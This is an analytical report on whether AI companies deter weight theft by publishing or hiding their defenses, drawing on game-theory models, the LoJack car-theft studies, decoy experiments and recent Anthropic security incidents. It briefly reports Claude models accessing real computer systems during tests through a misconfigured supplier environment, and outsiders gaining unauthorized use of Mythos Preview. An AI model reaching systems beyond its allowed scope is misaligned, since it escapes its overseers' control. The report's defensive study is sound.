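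In the running example, the strong company and the state are both better off if the state knows the company is strong. When the state attacks it by mistake, the state can expect to lose money, and the company runs a small risk of losing its weights. A weak company has no such common interest with the state, which profits on average from attacking it.

Bier's next exception applies when the attacker does not know where the valuable things are. A hacker looking for a company's secrets may not know which machines hold them, so decoy servers can waste the hacker's time. Heavier protection around one machine would show the hacker where to look. So a defender may want to hide what it spends on defense, or even guard some things of no value.

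Bier also mentions attackers who prefer hard targets, such as hackers who take pride in breaking into the Defense Department. Terrorists may get more publicity from striking the Pentagon than from striking an easy target. Publishing strong defenses attracts such people. This matters less for state attackers, who want the model weights rather than prestige, but a company that boasts of its security may still attract amateurs who test it for fun.

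### What spending reveals

A defender that spends money where it is weakest can show an attacker where to strike. The political scientist Robert Powell modeled this dilemma in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007). In his model, only the defender knows how vulnerable its sites are, but the attacker can see where the defender spends.

Suppose a company has two data centers. An attack would succeed 20% of the time at one and 10% of the time at the other, and the attacker does not know which is which. The company has $10 million to spend, and each $5 million spent on a site lowers the chance of success there by 2 percentage points. If the company spends everything on the weaker site, the chance there falls to 16%, but the attacker sees where the money went and strikes that site. If the company splits the money evenly, the chances fall to 18% and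 8%, and the attacker has to pick blindly and succeeds 13% of the time on average.

Powell finds that this concern generally takes priority when vulnerable sites are at least as hard to improve as the others. The defender then spends its money the same way however vulnerable each site is, so the attacker learns nothing from the spending. The result can reverse when vulnerable sites are easier to improve. If $5 million lowered the chance at the weaker data center by 5 points, spending everything there would bring both sites to 10%, which is better than the 11.5% average that an even split would then give.

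A company reveals less about which of its sites are weak if it publishes one standard for all of them and raises it everywhere at once than if it announces a large project to repair one building. Powell's argument matters less against an attacker that has already scouted the sites, because an announcement then tells the attacker little new.

Visible spending can also reveal how much there is to steal. Baumann and Friehe (2012), in *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information*, give the example of a surveillance camera outside a house, which makes burglary harder but also suggests that the owners have something worth protecting. If the camera halves a burglar's chance of success but more than doubles the expected loot, the house becomes a better target. In their model, owners may therefore spend too little on visible protection. Protection can also divert thieves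 to the neighbors, which gives owners a reason to spend too much.

The same thing could happen to an AI company. Suppose a state thinks a project's weights are worth $1 billion and that it has a 4% chance of stealing them. It expects to gain $40 million from an attack that would cost $50 million, so it stays away. The company then adds conspicuous new barriers, which lower the chance to 3%. If the state concludes from the barriers that the weights are worth $2 billion, it now expects to gain $60 million, so it attacks.

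How often this happens depends on what the attacker already knows. A state can judge the value of a released model by using it, so the company's security adds little information. It knows much less about an unreleased model or a secret research project, so the company's precautions may be the best clue to their value.

*Hide or Show* (Baumann, Denter and Friehe, 2019) models two kinds of owner, one with more valuable property than the other, who choose whether thieves can see their precautions. An equilibrium with visible precautions always exists in the model, while one in which both kinds of owner hide them exists only in restrictive circumstances. This does not show that owners are better off when thieves can see their precautions, because an equilibrium is a situation in which no one gains by changing only their own choice.

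Burglary figures suggest that precautions do not attract more thieves than they keep out. Baumann and Friehe cite American survey figures in which households earning between $15,000 and $25,000 a year suffered 32.8 burglaries per thousand, against 16.7 for those earning $75,000 or more. Richer households also spend more on protection. But they tend to live in safer neighborhoods too, so the effect of the precautions cannot be isolated from these figures.

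### Secrecy and lies over several rounds

A company faces the same attackers year after year, and a secret or a lie may not last that long. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) therefore models a defender that can tell the truth, say nothing or lie in each of several periods. The defender chooses between short-term measures, such as police patrols, and long-lasting equipment. The attacker knows there are two types of defender but not which one it faces.

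In one of their examples, 90% of defenders can run patrols cheaply. The other 10% find patrols expensive, so they buy new equipment, which protects less well at first, and falsely announce that they are running patrols. The target is worth 20 units to the attacker. An attack succeeds a third of the time against patrols and half of the time against new equipment, so attacking an honest defender is worth about 6.7 units and attacking a liar is worth 10. An attacker that hears an announcement of patrols expects an attack to be worth 7 units. If attacking costs 9, it stays away, even though attacking a liar would be worth more than that. The lie works because liars are rare. In the running example, weak companies could likewise bluff as long as few of them did.

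This works only if the cost of an attack is in a middle range. With the same numbers, an attacker whose cost is 6 units attacks whatever the defender tells it, and one whose cost is 10 never attacks, so the defender has no reason to lie to either. The running example has a similar range. A state that values the weights at less than $250 million doesn't attack even weak companies, and one that values them at more than $5 billion attacks strong companies too. A state's beliefs about a company's defenses affect its decision only if it values the weights between those two amounts.

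In another set of examples, a stronger defender accepts a small loss to stay silent because silence sets it apart from weaker ones. Its silence is closer to a signal of strength than to hiding. When an attack takes somewhat more resources, weaker defenders copy the silence a third of the time, and the attacker strikes 85% of silent defenders.

Zhuang and colleagues say that results favoring secrecy or deception were relatively rare in their model, even though both are common in practice. They suspect that game theory assumes attackers are more rational than they really are. They leave reputation for later work, though it matters to a company whose customers and regulators would punish it for lying.

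### Defenses that still work when the attacker knows them

Cryptographers settled a version of this question long ago. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Under the modern version of his principle, a system should be secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The key is the better part to keep secret because an army can change a stolen key in minutes but may need years to replace a cipher.

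The principle allows secrets if they are small and easy to replace. Decoy servers can come close to meeting this standard. Suppose a company announces that 5% of its servers are decoys and keeps moving them at random. An intruder who has to search 20 servers to find the weights has only a 36% chance (0.95^20) of avoiding every decoy, even after reading the announcement. The company needs to hide only the decoys' locations. The decoys must also look real, because an intruder who can recognize them from how they behave does not need to know where they are.

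Openness can also improve a defense by letting outsiders find its flaws. *Is this Paper Dangerous* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) describes how two researchers studied the fingerprint checks at American borders, using performance data that a government institute had put on its website. They found that terrorists could evade the checks by degrading the quality of their prints. They also found that taking prints from more fingers when a person's prints were poor would improve the system, even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The government was adopting a version of this remedy.

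Shapiro and Siegel conclude that a government should often release information when its own society can make better use of it than terrorists can. They were writing about small groups with few analysts. A major intelligence service has many more analysts, and it can keep any flaw it finds in a company's published defenses secret while the company waits for a volunteer to report it. The argument for publishing is therefore weaker against states, except where many outside experts have a reason to examine the defenses, as they do with widely used encryption software.

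In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the American law professor Peter Swire tried to explain when to disclose defenses and when to hide them. His announcement of the paper, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), contrasts the computer experts' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with the soldiers' cliché that loose lips sink ships. His model compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) calls the model semi-mathematical because it ranks its factors as high or low without giving them numbers.

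Whether a defender gains by publishing its defenses depends partly on how much attackers learn from each attack. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first soldier who comes along, but the others will walk around it. Attackers can probe software thousands of times and share what they find, so hiding how the software works does little to protect it. Secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, because people who don't know they are being overheard learn nothing from it.

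A company loses little by publishing a rule that blocks large downloads, because anyone can discover the limit by trying a few sizes. It has more to lose by describing a system that silently records unusual downloads for an investigator to read later. An intruder gets no such feedback from that system, so it stays secret longer.

### What publication costs

In the running example, publishing a defense deters the state only if the state's real chance of success stays below the break-even chance, which depends on the prize. The table compares two prizes, assuming that publishing convinces the state that the company is strong but raises the state's real chance of success from 1% to 3% or 6%. The gains and losses are averages.

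| What the company does | State values the weights at $1 billion | State values the weights at $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet (true risk 1%) | Attacks, loses $40 million | Attacks, loses $30 million |
| Publishes, and the risk rises to 3% | Stays away | Attacks, gains $10 million |
| Publishes, and the risk rises to 6% | Attacks, gains $10 million | Attacks, gains $70 million |

With a $1 billion prize, the defender gains by publishing its defenses if this raises an attack's chance of success to only 3%. If the chance rises to 6%, publication makes a previously unprofitable attack profitable for the state.

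The second column shows what happens if the company underestimates how much the weights are worth to the state. Suppose it believes they are worth $1 billion and publishes details that raise its risk of theft to 3%, below the 5% break-even chance. If they are actually worth $2 billion, the break-even chance is 2.5%, so the state attacks, and the company has tripled its risk of theft. Overestimating what an attack costs the state has the same effect.

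A company that is unsure of the prize can still work out whether publication is a good bet. Let *r* be its risk per attack if it keeps quiet, *R* the higher risk after it publishes, and *k* the chance that a state that would have attacked a silent company attacks anyway. Publication lowers the overall risk if

*k* × *R* < *r*

If publishing raises an attack's chance of success from 1% to 3%, *k* must be below one third for publishing to reduce the company's risk. The company must therefore be more than two-thirds sure that the state values the weights at less than $1.67 billion, the prize at which a 3% chance breaks even. If it thinks $1 billion and $2 billion are equally likely, publishing gives it an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 1% if it stays silent. If publishing raises the chance to 6%, the company must be more than five-sixths sure that the prize is below $833 million. If the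 attacker learned nothing useful from the publication, *R* would equal *r* and the company could not lose by publishing, which is Bier and colleagues' conclusion.

Future models make the calculation harder, because a company cannot take back what it has published. Details that were safe to release when its best model was worth $1 billion to a state may still describe how it protects a successor worth $2 billion. This is more likely for details about a data center, which is hard to rebuild, than for decoys and detection rules, which the company can change before then.

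Repeated attacks, by contrast, strengthen the case for publishing, as Swire's model suggests. Suppose a state attacks five times and learns enough from each failure to raise its chance of success by half a percentage point, from 1% on the first attempt to 3% on the fifth. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 9.6%. If the company had published everything at the start and the state had attacked anyway, the chance would be 14.1%. Publication would have raised the risk by about half, whereas it would have tripled the risk from a single attack. Publishing would be worthwhile as long as *k* was below about 68%.

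So far the calculation covers only the effect on the company that publishes. Suppose a state wants one advanced model and can attack only one of two companies. It knows that one is strong and the other weak, but not which. If it picks at random, it succeeds 10.5% of the time. If the strong company publishes, the state attacks the other one and succeeds 20% of the time. The strong company is safer, but the state's chance of getting a model nearly doubles. Bier finds the same conflict in her model, where separate owners spend too much on protection because each gains by pushing the attacker toward someone else. A single owner of both companies would strengthen the weak one before publishing anything about the strong one.

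This shift, which criminologists call displacement, matters less if the state has the resources to attack both companies. Its chance of at least one success would then be 20.8% before publication and 20% afterwards. By RAND's estimate, leading cyber powers run enough operations that they could often attack both, though perhaps not with their best teams. Car thieves have less capacity than states and have to choose. When American carmakers began marking the parts of some cars, thefts of unmarked cars rose.

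## Can defenses that nobody sees still deter?

Thieves can move from protected targets to unprotected ones only if they can tell them apart. If all targets look alike, thieves who fear the protected ones have to be wary of every target, so a hidden defense might also deter attacks on people who never bought it. The best evidence that this happens comes from car theft.

### Window bars and safes

Shavell's *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (1991) distinguishes precautions that burglars can observe before choosing a house, such as iron bars across a window, from those they cannot, such as a safe inside. Bars may send burglars to another house, and they reduce how much the others take by slowing them down. A safe also reduces what burglars take, but it doesn't deter them from breaking in because they don't know about it until they are inside.

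The result changes if many households buy safes, because burglary then pays less everywhere. Suppose burglars take $1,000 from a house without a safe and $500 from a house with one, and a break-in isn't worth the trouble for less than $800. If one house in a hundred has a safe, burglars expect $995 on average and go ahead. Once more than 40% of houses have one, burglars expect less than $800 and give up, which also protects the houses without safes. No single owner can deter burglars this way, so in Shavell's model households buy fewer safes than they would if they decided together. Households may also buy too many window bars, because the bars send burglars to the neighbors. Hotte and Van Ypersele find in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime* that visible protection always harms other owners.

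Shavell assumes that burglars have learned from long experience that some houses have safes, even though they can't tell whether a particular house has one. If burglars had never heard of safes, the safes would still protect some valuables but wouldn't prevent any break-ins.

### A hidden tracker in American cities

LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards, hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing outside the car shows it is there, so thieves are just as likely to take a car with LoJack as one without it, but the owner is much more likely to get it back. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), American police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall.

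Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, asked whether LoJack also reduced car theft in general. The device needed the cooperation of local police, so it spread market by market, starting in Massachusetts in 1986 and reaching 12 markets by the end of 1994. This let them see how theft changed as LoJack arrived in each market. Their data covered 57 cities of more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994 and included local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population, according to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides about the study.

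NBER reports that after LoJack became available, car theft fell 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach, with smaller declines outside the central cities. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year.

Yet only about 2% of cars in an area had LoJack five years after it arrived, so someone who steals a single car at random has a 98% chance of avoiding it. But professional thieves steal many cars and often sell them to chop shops, which take them apart for parts. *Lojack* gives the example of a city where 3% of cars have the device. A shop there that handles 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one equipped car (1 − 0.97^50), and a shop that handles 100 has a 95% chance. A single equipped car can lead the police to the shop, and LoJack helped them break up 53 chop shops in Los Angeles alone.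 A chop shop that receives the wrong car can lose its whole business, while burglars who come across a safe lose half of one haul, so deterring a chop shop can take much less coverage.

Buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit because nearly all of it came from thefts that other car owners avoided. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an additional device in high-crime areas was worth 15 times its cost to society, and they concluded that the market supplied too few.

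The city figures reflect everything that affected car theft after LoJack arrived. Crime was changing quickly in those years, and the cities with LoJack had more car theft than average, at about 18 thefts a year per thousand residents compared with 12 across all the cities in the data. But Ayres and Levitt found no appreciable change in other crimes. Better policing or a stronger economy would probably have reduced those too, so LoJack is a likely cause of much of the decline in car theft. The finding also suggests that car thieves did not simply switch to burglary.

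### A tracker that thieves could identify

In Mexico, thieves knew which cars to avoid. Ford paid for LoJack in every new car of certain models in four states, beginning with Jalisco in 2001, and its dealers advertised this in the local media. The transmitters were as well hidden as in Boston, but anyone could recognize the models that carried them.

In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to study the effects. Comparing the covered states with the others would exaggerate the benefit if thieves moved from the former to the latter, so he compared each group of cars with its own earlier record. The ranges in the table are based on his standard errors.

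| Cars | Thefts a year before the program | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in covered states | 247 | −119 | −123 to −115 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 | +12 to +32 |
| Other models in covered states | 3,873 | −298 | −761 to +165 |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 | −54 to +138 |

Thefts of equipped cars fell by 48%. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by 52%, offsetting about 18% of the averted thefts (22 of 119). The shift was strongest in states less than 320 kilometers away, where the risk to these models rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this to the trade in stolen parts. A chop shop with a customer for Ford Windstar parts can't use a different model, but it can get a Windstar from a nearby state.

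An earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Navarro's *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), was more pessimistic. It estimated that thefts of equipped cars fell by 55%, but that thefts in neighboring states replaced most of the averted ones. The published figure of 18% counts only the Ford models that carried LoJack in some states. The estimates for other models are too imprecise to show whether thieves turned to them too. The data cannot rule out an increase of 119 thefts a year among other models outside the covered states, which would cancel the entire reduction.

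The Mexican program also became partly hidden as the cars aged. Ford paid for the first year of tracking. After that, owners had to pay about $100 a year, and only 60% did. Thieves could not see who had renewed. According to Gonzalez-Navarro, theft risk was 51% lower in a car's first year and 44% lower in its second, so protection weakened only slightly. Perhaps thieves feared a 60% chance of a working tracker almost as much as a certainty. Or they may not have known that the service could lapse, in which case owners who stopped paying were still protected because thieves assumed their trackers worked.

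Mexican thieves could learn about LoJack from advertising, and American thieves from arrests and raids, whether or not they could tell which cars had it. Ayres (2007), in *freakonomics of car theft*, describes riding in a New Haven police car that followed a LoJack signal to the home of the car owner's cousin. The owner had arranged the theft to collect the insurance money. The owner had bought the car used and did not know it had a tracker, so the device could not have deterred the fraud it exposed.

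### Telling intruders about decoys

A company that announces its decoy servers but hides their locations puts intruders in much the same position as American car thieves. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues tested a version of this in the Tularosa study. They had more than 130 professional testers, whom organizations hire to break into their own networks, attack a simulated one. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they warned the testers about deception. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed the results for 123 of the testers.

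Each tester spent a day attacking a separate copy of the network, which had 50 real computers. About half the copies also contained 50 decoys, which responded to scans much as real computers did but could not be broken into. The full warning was "There may be deception on the network." For each group, the table gives the average number of successful attacks that testers reported and the average number of detected attempts to break into real computers with EternalBlue, a well-known method of attacking Windows machines.

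| Group | Testers | Successful attacks reported | EternalBlue attempts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| Warning only | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys only | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The decoys hindered the testers. Every tester who faced them set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real computer, although just scanning the network could trigger one. On several measures, the group that faced decoys and had been warned about deception made the least progress, which contradicts the common view that such deception works only while it is secret.

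A false warning had less effect. Testers who were told about deception that did not exist reported fewer successes than those who were told nothing, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. Some of the falsely warned testers still blamed imaginary traps for their failures, and one complained that the network was "filled with deception".

It is less clear how much the warning added to the effect of real decoys. Warned testers set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for the others, apparently because some of them went looking for the deception. Only 11 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned testers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that warned testers made less progress, but those testers may also have become better at leaving decoys alone. The researchers made many comparisons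 and omitted nonsignificant results for lack of space, so some reported differences may be due to chance. The wording of a warning may also matter, since testers in an earlier pilot study who knew specifically to expect decoys were slower to begin.

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) summarizes a series of experiments in which decoys slowed experienced testers, confused them and set off alarms. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* (Senft, 2023) reanalyzes data from this research, including the Tularosa study. Reanalysis can refine the original findings, but it cannot show whether a new group of attackers would behave the same way.

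The Tularosa study did not measure deterrence, because its testers started inside the network with instructions to attack. They could not decide the network wasn't worth attacking, and they risked nothing if they set off an alarm. The study is relevant to whether announcing a defense weakens it. If intruders succeed no more often after they learn that decoys exist, a company loses nothing by announcing them. But a single day on a simulated network is a limited test of this. More than half of the testers said their usual jobs lasted a week or longer, and a state attacker could spend months learning to recognize a company's decoys.

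### A handful of famous targets

If a state cannot tell strong companies from weak ones, the strong ones can protect the weak ones, just as cars with LoJack protected cars without it. Suppose there are five AI companies, and the state knows how many are strong but not which. As in the running example, attacks succeed 1% of the time against a strong company and 20% of the time against a weak one, and the state breaks even at a 5% chance of success. With four strong companies, the average chance of success is 4.8%, so the state leaves all five alone. With three, the average is 8.6%, so it attacks. If the state can identify a weak company, as Mexican thieves could identify unprotected cars, it attacks that company however strong the others are.

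Shavell's model assumes a neighborhood with so many households that no single owner's precautions affect the amount of burglary. In this group of five companies, however, the fourth to become strong protects all five. That company also gains much more from its own spending than a LoJack buyer did, because the state would otherwise attack it too.

But it is also harder for a weak company to hide in such a small group. Car thieves cannot investigate every parked car, whereas a state can spend months studying one company, probing its network and talking to former employees. If one company has a much better model than the rest, the state cares about its chance of success against that company, and will rely on the industry average only if it knows nothing more specific.

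In the Mexican results, thieves who wanted a particular Ford model looked for the same model in a less protected state. This suggests that an attacker who wants a particular AI company's weights would look for another copy somewhere less secure, such as a partner's data center. A company that hardens its main site may therefore shift attacks to its own other copies rather than to its competitors.

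Nor should AI companies expect LoJack's results from similarly low coverage. The reason is visible in the simple rule for a car thief's decision in Gonzalez-Navarro's working paper. A thief steals a car if

*B* × (1 − *P*) − *J* × *P* ≥ *C*

where *B* is the payment for the car, *P* the chance of failure, *J* the cost of going to jail and *C* the cost of the attempt. If 2% of cars have a tracker that always defeats the thief, and a thief would otherwise always succeed, *P* rises from zero to 2%. The expected payment falls by only 2%, which can hardly explain a large drop in theft. Most of the deterrence must come from what else a thief or a chop shop stands to lose. State hackers who stay in their own country have much less reason to fear arrest.

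In the running example, if only 2% of companies were strong, an attack on a randomly chosen company would succeed 19.6% of the time and bring the state an average profit of $146 million. To deter the state, each attack on a strong company would have to carry an additional penalty of $7.3 billion. If half of the companies were strong, an additional $110 million would be enough.

A state reuses its hacking tools and secret access from one operation to the next, much as car thieves reuse a chop shop. If a hidden sensor captured a tool at one company and that company warned the others, the tool could become useless everywhere. RAND puts the budget of a standard operation by a leading cyber power at up to $10 million, so a loss of $110 million would equal the budgets of 11 such operations at that maximum. An intelligence service might place that value on access that took years to build, but probably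 not on an ordinary tool.

LoJack also reduced the damage after a theft. According to NBER, the average loss was about $1,000 for a stolen car with LoJack and $4,000 for one without. A company cannot recover stolen weights in the same way, because the thief can make more copies. Detecting the theft after the weights have left does not reduce what the state has gained, so hidden monitoring makes a state less confident of success only if it expects the company to notice the intrusion in time to stop it.

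Conditions inside a company's network are closer to those of the car market. An intruder who has to search many servers is likely to touch a decoy and may lose the whole operation, just as a busy chop shop is likely to receive a car with LoJack. But decoys can deter a state only if it believes in them before it breaks in. Car thieves could see evidence of LoJack in the arrests of other thieves, while a state that has never lost an operation to a company's decoys has little evidence beyond the company's word that they exist.

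## Do state spies respond to stronger defenses?

The running example assumes that a state weighs its chance of success against the downsides of trying, and doesn't attack when the odds are poor. Car thieves seem to behave roughly like this. But government hackers are paid whether or not the operation works, so stronger defenses may not deter them at all.

### Why a state might keep trying

A state hacker who trips an alarm while working from another country may lose a few days' work and a rented server, and the hacker's government can deny knowing about it. Governments also tolerate a good deal of spying, since nearly all of them do it. The Strategist lists taboos among the mechanisms that can restrain attackers in cyberspace, but there is hardly any taboo against copying a rival's files. It also lists entanglement, meaning that an attack also hurts the attacker through its ties to the victim.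 Entanglement gives a state a reason not to crash a trading partner's banks, but much less reason not to copy a model.

Some strategists think deterrence is the wrong approach to cyberspace. Lonergan (2022) summarizes Michael Fischerkeller's view that rivals there are in "constant contact". Deterrence tries to prevent intrusions, but hackers on both sides are already inside each other's networks. Fischerkeller wants states to operate in cyberspace continuously and expects them to learn from experience what each will accept.

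Being able to try again does not by itself make an attack worthwhile. Twenty attempts on the strong company give a state only an 18% chance of success. If each attempt costs $50 million and the state stops once it succeeds, it would make about 18 attempts on average and spend $910 million for an expected gain of $182 million.

But states reuse their tools. Suppose $45 million of the $50 million cost pays for tools, and each attempt then costs only $5 million more. A single attempt still isn't worth making, but a campaign of up to twenty attempts costs about $136 million on average, and its expected gain is still $182 million. A defense that would deter one attack may therefore fail to deter a campaign.

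This assumes that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. If instead 1% of strong companies have a hole the state's tools can find, a state that failed on its first attempt would fail on the other nineteen too, and its overall chance of success would stay at 1%. Real campaigns probably fall between these cases, because companies keep changing their software and each change may open a new hole.

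A state is harder to deter when the prize is very large. If the weights are worth $10 billion, the break-even chance of success falls to 0.5%, and even an attack on the strong company costs $50 million and returns an expected $100 million. To deter the state, the company would have to cut the chance of success by more than half, or more than double the state's costs.

A prize of $10 billion is plausible. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI in March of that year and $380 billion for Anthropic in February. A stolen model is worth far less than the whole company, and the thief does not get the company's customers. Still, $10 billion is less than 3% of either valuation, and a government that thought advanced AI would decide its place in the world might pay that much for the best model.

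### What a failed attack uses up

The main argument that states do respond to defenses is that good hacking tools, and the people who can make them, are scarce. The most valuable tools exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's maker has not yet discovered. Each use gives the victim a chance to notice the attack, study the code and get the flaw fixed, and the state may then have to spend millions of dollars to replace the tool. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, advanced states can break into almost any target, but this expense leads them to choose their targets with some care. A company ranked 400th on China's list of targets might face only a moderate effort.

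In the example campaign, each attempt earns the state $5 million on average before the cost of its tools, so the tools have to last nine attempts to recover their $45 million cost. If the state keeps trying until it succeeds or the company exposes the tools, the campaign loses money when exposure happens in more than about one attempt in ten. A company could therefore make attacks unprofitable by catching a modest share of them, provided the state expects to be caught.

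Some scholars doubt that threats of retaliation deter hackers but think that denial can, if governments disrupt the hackers' operations as well as strengthening their own defenses. US Cyber Command does something like this. It has sent a team to Estonia to hunt for intruders in networks there, and it posts foreign malware where security companies can study it. In April 2021 it helped publish samples of Russian malware from the SolarWinds break-in, in which hackers reached many organizations through a single supplier's software. An AI company has no authority to raid a foreign intelligence service's servers, but it can share the malware it catches. A published sample proves that a state has lost a tool, but not that the state attacked less often afterwards.

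There is little evidence on how states respond to stronger defenses, but it suggests that they tend to go around them rather than give up. When Chinese hackers stole the plans for the F-35, they went after some of the less secure companies working on the fighter and used that access to reach others. Microsoft, Google and Apple have made it much more expensive to hack any one person than it was in 2000, and states responded by investing more in finding flaws. In both examples, which come from the same talk, the attackers clearly noticed the defenses. But both concern attacks that went ahead, so they don't show how many others did not.

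The scarcity may also be easing. Anthropic (2026), in a September report on how attackers use its models, found that AI lets them work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. A state that can exploit a newly published flaw before companies fix it does not need to risk a secret one, and it loses very little if the attempt fails. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, which would leave a state less time to use its secret ones, so the net effect is uncertain. In the example, if the total cost of an attempt fell below $10 million, the state would attack even the strong company for a $1 billion prize.

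### What a state can find out for itself

So far, the state has known only that half of companies have strong defenses. A real intelligence service can learn more by testing a company's defenses, recruiting its employees and reading what it publishes.

A state learns little about a company's defenses from a failed attack. In the example, a strong company stops 99% of attacks and a weak one stops 80%. A state that starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then has one attack blocked, should raise its confidence that the company is strong only from 50% to 55%. If the attack succeeds, it should be 95% sure that the company is weak. If the state judges each attempt separately, it would stop attacking once it was 79% confident that the company is strong, which takes seven blocked attacks in a row. About a fifth of weak companies would also block seven in a row, and a strong company would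 have run a 7% risk of losing its weights over those attacks.

Probes that take less effort have the same drawback. If an employee ignores a fraudulent email, the attacker learns only that one way in failed that day. Since an intruder needs only one route, that failure reveals little about the rest of the target's defenses. An email that works gives the attacker a foothold, though the system it opens might be a decoy.

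People inside a company know far more, and Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that AI researchers often change employers and take secrets with them. States have also collected material that helps them recruit. The Chinese hackers who broke into the US Office of Personnel Management took 22 million records, including forms on which applicants for security clearances had described their debts and romantic relationships. The CIA kept its staff records in a different database, but that did not protect officers posing as diplomats, because China could look for American diplomats who should have had a file and didn't. An intelligence service that can do this may also learn something from the subjects a company avoids.

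A state has good reason to believe its own informant, but less reason to believe a company's press release. Hidden defenses might therefore deter the intelligence services that are best at uncovering them. But an employee who knows that the monitoring is good often knows how it works, so the state may learn from the same person that an attack is difficult and how to make it easier.

Companies also publish accounts of their own failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models, running without their usual safeguards during tests, got into real computer systems because an outside supplier's test environment was misconfigured. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August assessment of its own risks, notes that Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review. It also quotes Anthropic's admission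 that its after-the-fact monitoring does not yet cover every employee, or all AI use in its most sensitive computing clusters. Other developers can use these disclosures to check for the same gaps, but a foreign service can also use them to see where a company was slow to notice trouble.

### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, a group with no known state backing worked out enough about Anthropic to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that Anthropic planned to let only a limited number of companies test it. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), the group, a handful of people in a private online forum, got access on the day Anthropic announced that plan and then used the model regularly. The Next Web relayed that they apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named the addresses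 of other models. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group learned about Anthropic's habits from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup.

Anthropic at first confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes what the company later disclosed in its August Risk Report. A few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two weeks. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or breached its core networks. The month, the model and the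 route through a vendor match the press reports, so this is very probably the same incident, although the accounts differ on how the group got in.

The intruders gained use of a model, which is much easier than getting its weights, so the incident reveals little about how well Anthropic protects the weights. It does show how a breach at one company can weaken another's defenses. If the press accounts are right, the model's address was secret only as long as outsiders did not know Anthropic's naming habits, and another company's breach had already revealed those. Anthropic also needed a tip to learn of the intrusion, which suggests that its own monitoring had missed it. The Risk Report acknowledged that before April a hostile person could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors. These intruders showed their results to a journalist, but a state could have used the same opening more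 patiently and kept the results secret.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside paper, treats the incident and two other Anthropic lapses from March as signs of weak security overall. In those two lapses, a misconfigured website system revealed Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. The paper still rates leading AI companies in general at about SL3.

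A foreign service that reasoned this way might change its decision even if a company's defenses around the weights had not changed. Suppose it is 85% sure that the company is strong, so it estimates its chance of success at 3.9%, below break-even. It then reads about a lapse that is twice as likely at a weak company as at a strong one. Its confidence drops to 74%, its estimated chance of success rises to 6%, and it attacks.

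### Brundage's reply to the pessimists

If a determined state will attack however strong it believes the defenses are, expensive security can look like a waste of money. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, jokingly calls people who think so "security doomers", but he takes their case seriously in an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. Iran guarded its Natanz uranium plant closely, yet the United States and Israel sabotaged it with the Stuxnet attack, which reportedly cost about $1 billion. At the time of the essay, no AI company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition, so a security measure that slowed research by half would have been ruinous. The companies also could not demand security clearances from everyone, because so many of their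 researchers are not American citizens.

Brundage would protect a model's weights more heavily than most research ideas. He thinks most ideas are too hard to guard, since an employee can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. The weights are easier to protect because they are a large file, so limits on data transfer can slow their theft. Almost nobody needs a copy to use the model, so a company can serve millions of people while making it very hard to move the file out of the data center. Brundage would require several people to approve any transfer, allow only certain kinds of data through the cables, and hire well-funded testers to attack these defenses repeatedly.

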